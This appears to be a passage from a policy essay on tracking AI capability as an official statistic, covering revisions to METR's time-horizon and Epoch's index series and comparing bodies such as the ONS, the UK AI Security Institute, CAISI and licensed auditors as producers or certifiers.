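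Epoch documents its method inconsistently. The FAQ says that a model needs at least four benchmark evaluations to get a score, while the methodology page requires at least four scores between 10 and 90 percent. A model with four results, one of them 95 percent, would qualify under the first rule but not the second. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* says that the separate indices for mathematics and software engineering still use part of the old method, and that the one for cybersecurity may lag behind the main index. Epoch keeps a dated changelog for its database of AI models, and the index would benefit from one too.

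People already bet on the Epoch Capabilities Index, at least with play money. Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* is a forecasting market with ranges such as 170–175 and 175–180. Under its creator's rule for revisions, the market uses the latest official scores at the end of the year, but if their meaning changes, the person who settles it may adjust the scores or declare the question ambiguous. Claude Fable 5.2's score of 174 is one point below the next range, so a small revision could decide who wins. The traders depend on that person's judgement, without a legal procedure like the one that protects British bondholders.

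### Numbered versions at Artificial Analysis

Artificial Analysis issues its Intelligence Index in numbered versions. Version 5 came out in October 2026, about nine months after version 4. The index is a weighted average of a model's scores on a set of benchmarks, so every score falls when harder tests replace easier ones, even though the models are no worse. The move to version 4 lowered the top score from 73 to about 50.

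The version number is a useful warning, like the flag that marks a break in an official series, but only when it is reported with the score. A company that quoted its score of 73 from one version beside a competitor's 50 from the next would mislead people, even though both scores are accurate.

Multiplying the old scores by 50 ÷ 73 (so a 60 becomes a 41) converts them correctly to the new version only if the harder tests lowered every model's score in the same proportion. Older models usually lose much more when the new tests involve long tasks with tools, which they were never good at. Old scores should therefore be reported under the old version, and a model should get a score on the new version only if the company tests it again.

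### Models that nobody can test again

Retesting an old model is often impossible because developers withdraw models after a year or two, and a model that runs only on its developer's servers is then unavailable. Price statisticians, by contrast, can price an old basket and a new one in the same month because shops still sell most of the goods in both. Unlike a discontinued product, a withdrawn model may also be the only one that represents its period on the chart.

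METR said it left 19 of its 33 models out of Time Horizon 1.1 because some were no longer available, some needed major changes to the software that lets models use tools, and some had been too weak when they came out to affect the trend. It managed to run an early GPT-4 and o1-preview on the new tasks shortly before OpenAI withdrew both models.

For the period before 2023, METR joined its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 to the new ones without adjusting them. The combined series has the same doubling time as before, 196 days, but the join creates a break between GPT-3.5 and the first GPT-4. Under the old suite, GPT-3.5 had a horizon of 36 seconds and GPT-4 had 5.4 minutes, nine times as long. In the combined series, GPT-3.5 still has 36 seconds but GPT-4 has 3.5 minutes, less than six times as long. The ratio between them is about a third smaller because METR measured the two models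 with different tasks.

Linking through GPT-4 would restore the ninefold gap by reducing GPT-3.5's horizon to 23 seconds. Linking through the November 2023 version would reduce it to 15 seconds, and there is no strong reason to prefer either model. Linking also assumes that the new suite changes all the early models' horizons by the same proportion, which METR's table makes doubtful.

A better method would be to recalculate the horizons of all 33 models on 115 tasks that they have all attempted, which METR could do without running any model again. Of its original 170 tasks, METR removed 15 and changed 53, leaving 102 the same. In 13 of the 53, it changed only the estimate of how long people take, so the models' old attempts are still valid. Estimates from fewer tasks would be less precise, but they would show how much of the January revision came from the change of tasks. The older results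 also come from the old testing software, though METR found that this made little difference overall.

To make this possible in future revisions, trackers could carry over a core of unchanged tasks from each version to the next, much as the American unemployment survey keeps most of its households from month to month. But the longer a task stays in use, the more likely developers are to have trained on something like it. METR could limit that risk by keeping a core of perhaps a third of the tasks private and replacing part of it at each revision.

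Epoch has much less trouble with withdrawn models, because it can use scores that others recorded when the models were available. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index* explains that the index includes old tests that today's models have mastered, such as GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Models that took some old and some new tests link the two. A withdrawn model stays in the index permanently, but Epoch has to rely on whatever scores exist. Many came from the developers, who may have published only their best ones, so Epoch also runs its own tests and collects results from independent leaderboards.

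Open-weight models are another partial solution, because anyone who has saved the files can run them years later. A tracker could test the same few open-weight models on every new version of its suite as fixed reference points. These models are usually some months behind the best closed models, so they would help little in checking the top of the scale. Developers could help by keeping withdrawn models available to a few trackers for several years, which would take some computing power but reveal nothing new about the models.

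### Is AI moving too fast for a calendar?

Trackers could reasonably object that statistical rules are designed for things that change slowly. European agencies re-anchor their national accounts every five years, while METR's enlarged task suite was out of date after about four months. If METR had waited for a fixed date to replace its tasks, its series might have been useless for even longer.

A tracker can schedule revisions to its published estimates, even though it cannot schedule the release of new models. Readers want an estimate for a model such as GPT-7 within weeks of its release, but adding that estimate to a series does not require changing the numbers already in it. METR did not need to release Time Horizon 1.1 in any particular week of January.

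A fixed schedule matters because trackers usually have several possible improvements waiting that would change the results in different directions. METR's note from March found that most reasonable changes to its curve fitting would shorten the horizons of recent models, in some cases by up to 35 percent. One of these changes, using the same steepness for all models, best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit. ErnestScribbler found that counting people's failed attempts would lengthen horizons by 28 to 47 percent. Without a schedule, a tracker could unintentionally adopt one of these changes just when it makes a new model look more or less impressive.

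Under a workable rule, trackers would change tasks, methods and anchors only on dates announced a year ahead, perhaps once a quarter. They would correct errors as soon as they confirmed them, and publish a log entry giving the size of the effect and the models affected. They would also save a complete, dated copy of the series on every revision date and after every correction, and somebody else would hold a second copy.

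Each part of this rule has a precedent among the trackers. METR corrected its regularization error between scheduled changes, as the rule would have required, and has published the data for both versions of its series. Epoch's indices for mathematics and software engineering already hold each benchmark's difficulty and slope fixed while estimating the models' abilities. If the main index did the same between revision dates, new models could be added without changing old scores, and all scores would be revised together once a quarter.

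With quarterly dates, a tracker could also see when its task suite would soon need replacing. At a doubling time of 131 days, the longest time horizon grows about 1.6-fold in three months, so a suite that is reliable up to 16 hours needs replacing by the next date once the best model reaches about 10 hours. Opus 4.6 passed 10 hours in February, so METR would have known then that it needed longer tasks by the spring.

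Knowing this would not have produced the long tasks, which are slow to write and expensive to time, and a small tracker may miss its own deadline. Statistics agencies miss theirs too, and they are supposed to announce and explain the delay. If the new tasks aren't ready, the tracker can publish the old series with its warning and say when it expects to try again. It can also publish an improved method as an experimental series until the next revision date, so readers who want the best current estimate don't have to wait.

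The calendar's dates would have to take account of when developers withdraw their models. Developers often announce a withdrawal months ahead, which gives a tracker enough time to run the next version of its tasks on the model first. METR did this for two models in Time Horizon 1.1, and a calendar would let it plan to do so for all the important ones.

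## Which body could hold the role?

Somebody has to keep the calendar, the archive of old versions and the log of corrections that a series on AI capability needs. The work divides into three jobs that different bodies can do.

Setting standards means defining the quantity and listing what every producer must disclose, as the International Conference of Labour Statisticians does for unemployment. Producing the series means running the tests or surveys and publishing the results on time, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics does. Certifying means checking someone else's series against published standards and announcing whether it meets them, as the Office for Statistics Regulation (OSR) does in Britain.

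A body that sets standards needs good experts and enough member countries for its standards to matter, but it doesn't need access to unreleased models. A body that produces measurements needs engineers, computing power and models to test. A certifier needs the right to inspect everything and must have no stake in the result.

### What the job requires

Any of these bodies needs legal protection, so that a minister or sponsor can't change its methods or close it after an awkward result. Its staff need the technical skill to judge tests of AI models. It needs some power to obtain data, at least if the series is to include unreleased models. It has to keep test questions and company data secret and produce numbers that other countries can accept and compare. It should also be separate from the people who promote AI and the people who regulate it.

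A ministry that wants AI investment has a reason to prefer some results to others. Companies will share as little as they can with a regulator if they expect a penalty when a score crosses a threshold. Statistical agencies avoid this problem by using firms' answers only for statistics.

In 2021 Jess Whittlestone, then at the University of Cambridge, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed that governments build the capacity to measure and monitor AI's capabilities and effects, starting with pilot projects. They argued that ordinary lawmaking could not keep up with the technology, and that officials without their own measurements would depend on what companies told them. Britain and the United States set up testing institutes two years later, but mainly to look for dangers, which doesn't require running the same test every quarter.

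The table gives a rough judgement of each candidate as it stood in late 2026.

| Candidate | Legal protection | Technical skill in AI | Power to obtain data | Distance from promotion and regulation | Secrecy | International reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National statistical offices | Strong in Europe, weaker in the US | Low | Strong for surveys, untested for models | High | Strong | High |
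| UK AI Security Institute | Weak | High | Voluntary access only | Low since July 2026 | Strong | Medium |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Weak | High, small staff | Voluntary access only | Low | Strong | Medium |
| Measurement institutes | Varies | Growing | None over AI companies | Medium | Good | High |
| OECD | Own treaty, but no statistics act | Outside experts | None | Medium | Limited | High, without China |
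| Network of AI institutes | None of its own | High | None of its own | Same as its members | Same as its members | Ten members |
| UN scientific panel | General Assembly resolution | Outside experts | None | High | Limited | Highest |
| Non-profit trackers | Contracts only | High | Voluntary access only | Far from government, close to companies | Good | No formal standing |

### National statistical offices

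Statistical offices have the statutes, release calendars and confidentiality practices that the other candidates lack. They already measure how many people and firms use AI. Eurostat found that 13.5 percent of EU firms with ten or more staff used it in 2024 and 20 percent in 2025, and the US Census Bureau asks businesses about their use every two weeks. But these surveys can't measure what the models are able to do, because a firm that drafts letters with an old chatbot counts the same as one that runs a team of the newest agents.

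Statistics offices might have the power to obtain data about AI models, but nobody has tested it. Lievesley (2024), in the *Independent Review of the UK Statistics Authority*, which the British government commissioned, explains that a 2017 law gave the Office for National Statistics (ONS) more access to data held by public and private bodies. She found widespread disappointment with the results. Government departments had been slow to share data even with each other, more from habit than because the law forbade it. If the ONS struggles to get records from other government departments, it would probably struggle to get an unreleased model from a company in San Francisco.

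A statistics office would also have to compete with the high salaries at AI companies to hire specialists. Robert Devereux found that ONS leaders had favoured ambitious new projects over the core surveys, and an AI capability series would be another such project. American agencies have lost too many staff to take on much new work.

A more modest role would suit them better. Statisticians know how to set quotas for a sample, recruit people for timing exercises and write a revision policy, and could do this for a body that tests models. The Royal Statistical Society's *AI policy and the role of statistics in evaluation and regulation* (2026), a letter to the British minister for AI, supports this division of labour. It argues that questions about a model's reliability and uncertainty are statistical questions, and that British regulation has developed faster than the ability to evaluate AI.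 It recommends clear responsibility for finding gaps in regulation, powers for regulators to demand evidence about high-risk systems, and more statisticians across the regulators. These recommendations are about judging particular systems in use, but statisticians hired for that purpose could also work on a series.

### The UK AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute has the best testing record of the public bodies. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release and with attracting strong engineers despite paying less than private companies. Several other national institutes use Inspect, its testing software.

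The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, is the closest any government has come to publishing an official capability series. Its staff drew on two years of tests of more than 30 models and reported, for example, that the success rate on apprentice-level hacking tasks had risen from about a tenth in early 2024 to about half. Jade Leung, then the institute's chief technology officer, called the report "the most robust public evidence from a government body so far", according to Computer Weekly. That is probably right, though other governments had published little comparable evidence. The institute did not name the models, so outsiders could not rerun the tests on the same ones or add a new model to the trend.

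In July 2026 the Prime Minister broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had housed the institute. According to the government's fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), the institute moved to the Cabinet Office, together with AI strategy and the job of getting the civil service to use more AI. The Prime Minister's office gained an AI Taskforce to drive the overall strategy and "unlock the opportunities" AI holds for growth. In September Leung became both vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to the Taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026).

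This is a sensible way to get technical advice to ministers quickly, but an awkward arrangement for a statistical series, because the ministers who promote AI would also be in charge of the people who measure it. A body's statute and its accountability to Parliament matter more than its department. The UK Statistics Authority has both, although the Cabinet Office was its sponsor when Lievesley reviewed it.

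The institute's access to models depends on companies and on a foreign government. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British testers until American agencies had finished their own reviews. It wanted to make sure that US systems were secure before partners got the models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The administration reversed the decision, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), and Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. A quarterly series could have continued despite a gap that short, and the request did not affect models already on sale, but the institute had no legal means to get the models back.

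In November, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee pointed out in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that the institute is not a regulator, and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access to models or action when the institute and a company disagree about a model's safety. They list the lack of statutory powers for access as one of ten gaps in the British system.

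Campaigners and think tanks disagree about what the institute should become. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* recommends an independent technical body at arm's length from ministers, which would develop the science of evaluation and support outside assessors but would not regulate. ControlAI, a campaign group, wants an independent regulator that can enforce safety standards. The first proposal is better for producing a statistical series, because companies would have less reason to hide information from a body that can't punish them.

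Parliament could follow the model of statistical law by requiring companies to give the institute what it asks for and forbidding the institute to pass it to anyone who issues penalties. But a tester who discovers that a model can help someone make a pathogen can't keep quiet about it, as a statistician can about a shopkeeper who is hiding income. So the institute could not honestly promise to use its findings only for statistics while it also looks for dangers. A separate team with separate tests could make that promise, and it would measure ordinary abilities such as software work, where a high score is not alarming by itself.

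### The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The American counterpart, CAISI, is part of NIST, which belongs to the Commerce Department. Jake Taylor, who helped set up the federal effort at NIST in 2023, thinks its main mistake was not putting evaluation teams inside the leading AI companies (Taylor, 2026, *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*). The small team had neither the money nor the access to do that, and he says the gap has not closed.

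Taylor wants CAISI to publish some of its evaluations. An executive order of June 2026 provides for a classified benchmark of hacking ability, which the government will use to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". There are good reasons to keep such a test secret, but a result that outsiders can't see, and that determines how the government treats a company, is very unlike an official statistic. Taylor proposes adding a public tier, beginning with biodefence, child safety and methods for tracing synthetic material, and wants federal agencies to ask for its results when they buy AI.

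He responds to the worry that adversaries would exploit public tests by noting that NIST publishes the algorithms that protect federal systems, and that people trust them because they are public. The comparison works for methods but not for test questions. An encryption algorithm is no weaker after an attacker has read it, but an AI test is less informative once a developer has trained a model on its questions.

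CAISI is also part of the Commerce Department, which exists to help American business. In a 2025 evaluation, CAISI rated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek behind American ones on performance, cost and security. The result may well be correct, but a reader in Beijing would notice that link to American business. In 2026 the department also weakened the protections of its own statistical agencies, so it would be a risky home for a series whose main advantage was independence.

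### Measurement institutes

National measurement institutes maintain physical standards such as the kilogram and the second, and calibrate instruments against them. The American institute is NIST, and the British one is the National Physical Laboratory. Britain also launched a Centre for AI Measurement in November 2026, which is too new to have a track record.

AI testers could copy the key comparisons run by national metrology institutes, in which several institutes measure the same object and publish how far their results differ. For AI, five institutes could each run the same saved copy of an open-weight model on the same tasks. If their scores were spread over eight points, a three-point difference between two models tested by different institutes would be weak evidence that one is better. AI trackers rarely know how much scores for the same model vary between testers.

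Measuring a model is harder than weighing a block of metal, because a developer can change the model's result by studying the test. Measurement institutes also have no agreed unit of AI capability to maintain. They would be most useful for checking that different testers get the same result, once someone else has decided what to measure.

### The OECD, the institutes' network and the UN panel

The OECD has experience getting governments to agree on definitions, and through PISA it has persuaded dozens of countries to give pupils a common test. It could do for AI what labour statisticians did for unemployment. It is a weaker candidate to produce the series, because it has no laboratory for testing models, its capability indicators rely heavily on expert judgement, and their first update is late.

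NAAIMES, the network of government AI institutes, has the testers the OECD lacks. Its members have run joint exercises in which several institutes test the same model, much like a key comparison. But the network is a forum for national bodies, so it can't protect one member from another. Britain and the United States both belonged to it when the White House asked companies to stop sharing models with the British institute.

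The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has the widest membership. The General Assembly created it in August 2025, with 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity. They summarise existing research each year but run no tests. The United States, where most of the leading developers are based, opposed the appointment of the panel's members in February 2026. The panel could help a definition gain acceptance in countries outside the OECD, including China, but it depends on measurements made by others, and its work would be the first to suffer if nobody produced good ones.

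### Non-profit trackers

METR and Epoch AI already do the work that any public body considered for the role would have to learn. They have data series covering several years, outsiders have checked their methods in detail, and they are independent of ministers. But they have no statutory basis, and they need companies' permission to see anything that is not on sale.

They also depend on donors, who can lose interest. Public funding is not much safer unless someone protects it. During the pandemic the ONS ran a large survey of coronavirus infections, which stopped in March 2023 after the UK Health Security Agency withdrew funding. Lievesley uses the case to argue that the Statistics Authority should raise the alarm when other departments stop paying for important data. She also worried that outside commissions could distort the ONS's priorities. Whoever produced an AI series would need several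 years of guaranteed funding from someone with no say over the results.

### Certifying other people's statistics

Under the British model, government can judge the quality of a series without producing it. The OSR's code of practice centres on trustworthiness, quality and value. The OSR assesses official statistics against the code, labels those that meet it (now as "accredited official statistics"), and publicly reports concerns about quality or misuse. Lievesley found that foreign statisticians admired this office, which is unique to Britain.

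Producers outside government may adopt the code voluntarily and publish a statement of how they follow it. METR or Epoch AI could do so now, though they would need some staff time and a release calendar. But only official statistics can get the label. Ministers could make a particular tracker eligible by designating its statistics as official by order under the 2007 act. The route would be easier for the AI Security Institute, because if the Cabinet Office declared the institute's trend figures to be official statistics, the OSR could assess them under existing law.

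An assessment of METR's time horizons would probably begin by identifying gaps in METR's documentation, which METR could then fill to get a public verdict. A legislator could learn from that verdict whether a competent outsider who has seen the private tasks thinks the number is fit to use, which the length of a methods paper can't show.

The OSR and the largest producer it regulates, the ONS, both belong to the UK Statistics Authority and answer to its board. Lievesley spent much of her review on this arrangement. People who worked in the system told her it functioned well but looked "strange on paper", while some users complained of "cosiness". She found that the two were more separate than critics realised. The head of the regulator reports to the Authority's chair, not to the National Statistician, who neither controls the regulator's budget nor attends the committee that oversees it.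 She saw no tangible evidence that closeness had harmed the statistics. She concluded that the arrangement was fit for purpose, but that the government should rewrite the act to match current practice and the ONS should publish a yearly account of its response to the regulator's recommendations.

Her conclusion is well supported on interference, since she talked to about 100 people and watched the regulator's committee question the ONS on sensitive subjects. Her report is weaker evidence that the regulator prevents bad statistics, because the Labour Force Survey was already failing by then. A regulator can remove a label and publish its concerns, but it can't make the producer spend money on interviewers.

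A shared parent body would be harder to defend for AI. The arrangement Lievesley judged had been running for 16 years, and a parliamentary committee scrutinised it. A new AI body that produced its own series and certified its competitors' series would have neither that record nor that scrutiny, and the competitors it marked down would say it was protecting its own product. Cavanaugh and Camilleri's plan for the British AI testing market avoids this problem. The institute would help set the requirements, and the UK Accreditation Service, which already accredits testing laboratories, would certify the firms that met them.

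### Licensed verification organisations

American legislators have concentrated on a different kind of outside check, the independent verification organisation. This is an expert body, licensed or approved by the state, that assesses whether an AI system meets set criteria for safety and trustworthiness. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) lists the laws and bills.

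| Place | Status | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia | Law, April 2026 | Asks a state commission to study whether verification organisations would be useful |
| Connecticut | Law, May 2026 | Pilot in which the state may choose up to five organisations to test systems against its risk standards |
| Illinois | Law, July 2026 | Large frontier developers must have yearly independent audits of catastrophic risk from 2028 |
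| California | Law, September 2026 | State agency designates qualified organisations; no developer has to use one |
| US Congress | Discussion draft, June 2026 | Organisations licensed mainly by CAISI would assess frontier models for catastrophic risk |
| US Congress | Bill, July 2026 | Large developers would need an assessment every six months from an organisation licensed through the Commerce Department |

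The California and Illinois schemes complement each other. California defines who is qualified to audit but doesn't require anyone to hire them, while Illinois requires developers to hire an auditor. Neither settles who should choose and pay the auditor. Kalkar and colleagues observe that outside evaluation currently happens when a developer agrees to it or commissions it, so the developer controls the terms.

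The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from companies that opted in, and assign an auditor to each job. Companies would pay for their audits without choosing the auditor, so an auditor would not lose the next contract by being strict. Because participation is optional, the companies with the most to hide could stay out, just as the households that refuse a survey may be the ones it most needs to reach. Laws like Illinois's could close that gap by making the audits compulsory.

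Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has suggested a standards body funded by the leading labs and modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that supervises American stockbrokers. Companies would volunteer their models for testing up to thirty days before release. Taylor objects that this would place measurement inside the institutions being measured.

Even a perfect system of verification would not produce a time series. A country could pass every car in a yearly roadworthiness test for fifty years and learn nothing about how much faster cars had become. Kalkar and colleagues want each finding to apply only to a particular version of a system, in a particular setting and for stated uses, and to lapse when the system changes. That is right for a certificate, because a hospital should not rely on a test of last year's model. But to produce a series, the tester has to measure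 the same thing in last year's model and this year's, in conditions as similar as possible, and express the result as a quantity that can go up or down.

Whether a system is verified also depends on its risk. Kalkar and colleagues note that a model may need an outside check when it screens job applicants but not when it drafts emails. An average of the results of these checks would describe the systems that worried legislators most, and it would change whenever their concerns changed.

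### A protected federal body after the Slaughter decision

Supreme Court rulings complicate any plan for an independent American producer. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, although the law allowed him to remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Court had upheld that protection in 1935 in *Humphrey's Executor*, and many later agencies copied it. In the Slaughter case the Court sided with the president. The Federation of American Scientists expects this ruling and *Loper Bright*, the 2024 decision that ended judges' deference to agencies' readings of unclear laws, to erode neutral technical oversight by independent agencies.

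Congress could still pass a law saying that the head of a federal AI statistics office may be dismissed only for misconduct, but it could no longer count on the courts to enforce it. The office's lawyers would argue that, unlike the Trade Commission, which investigates and sues companies, the office only measures and publishes. That argument has some force, but in a 2021 case about a housing finance regulator the Court had already said that the extent of an agency's authority does not settle whether Congress can protect its head from dismissal.

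Congress could also protect the office in ways that don't depend on who can be dismissed. It could fix the release dates in law, require the office to deposit its data outside the executive branch on the day of publication, and fund it for several years at a time. A president could still replace the office's head, but the replacement would have to miss a public deadline or contradict a public archive to hide a result.

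Congress could also give the work to the GAO, its own audit office, whose head serves for 15 years and whom only Congress can remove. In 1986 the Supreme Court ruled that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out executive functions. The GAO therefore could not license or punish AI companies, but publishing measurements is much like what it does already. It would need engineers it does not have, and it would still answer to politicians, though in Congress rather than the executive branch.

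The clearinghouse is partly an answer to the same problem. The Federation reasons that if presidents can now control agencies more closely, private organizations should keep doing the testing, with federal agencies overseeing them. This makes it harder for a president to change a particular result. But the president would still control the people who accredit the testers, and could change which testers get work.

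### Four designs

A British institute at arm's length from government, with its own statute and a published series, is the design closest to a statistical agency. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think Britain could act as an honest broker because its institute is a product of neither AI superpower. Critics can answer that Britain is not very neutral, since it depends on Washington's goodwill for access to models and wants AI companies to invest. The institute could meet much of this criticism by limiting the series to models on general sale and publishing task-level results. Readers in other countries who doubted the results could then test the same models on similar tasks, much as Alberto Cavallo independently measured Argentine prices. No government could interrupt the series by asking companies to withhold a model from the institute.

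Certifying the existing trackers would be quicker and cheaper, since they already have the staff and the data. But an official label could make a number look more dependable than it is, and a tracker could leave as soon as the certifier became demanding. The certifier can reduce these risks by making the label conditional on a release calendar, a revision policy and a full copy of the series in someone else's archive. A tracker that left would publicly lose the label, and another body could continue the series from the last certified version. Finding a certifier with enough technical skill would be harder. The OSR's assessors are statisticians, so they would need testers from an AI institute to read the private tasks, and that institute could not then run a competing series.

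In a third design, an international body would set one definition and several countries would produce figures under it. This would do the most to make the figures comparable. International agreement can be slow, and the labour statisticians took from 1982 to 2013 to replace one definition of unemployment with the next. However, only the concept needs that much agreement. The OECD or NAAIMES could define a time horizon, specify who counts as an expert and list what producers must disclose. Producers would choose the tasks and replace them every few months. The definition of unemployment has likewise stayed in use through many changes of questionnaire.

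The last possibility is to compile a series from compulsory audits. Auditors would have a legal right to look inside companies, which the voluntary trackers lack, but the audits would happen too seldom. At the rate METR found in January, the longest time horizon grows nearly sevenfold in a year, so a yearly audit would miss most of the changes along the way. The audits could still be used to correct a faster series once a year, as unemployment insurance records are for American payroll figures. If every auditor ran the same tasks and recorded the results in the same format, a tracker could compare its estimates for public models with what the auditors found inside the companies, and correct its trend. Somebody would have to write the tasks and the format before the Illinois audits start in 2028.
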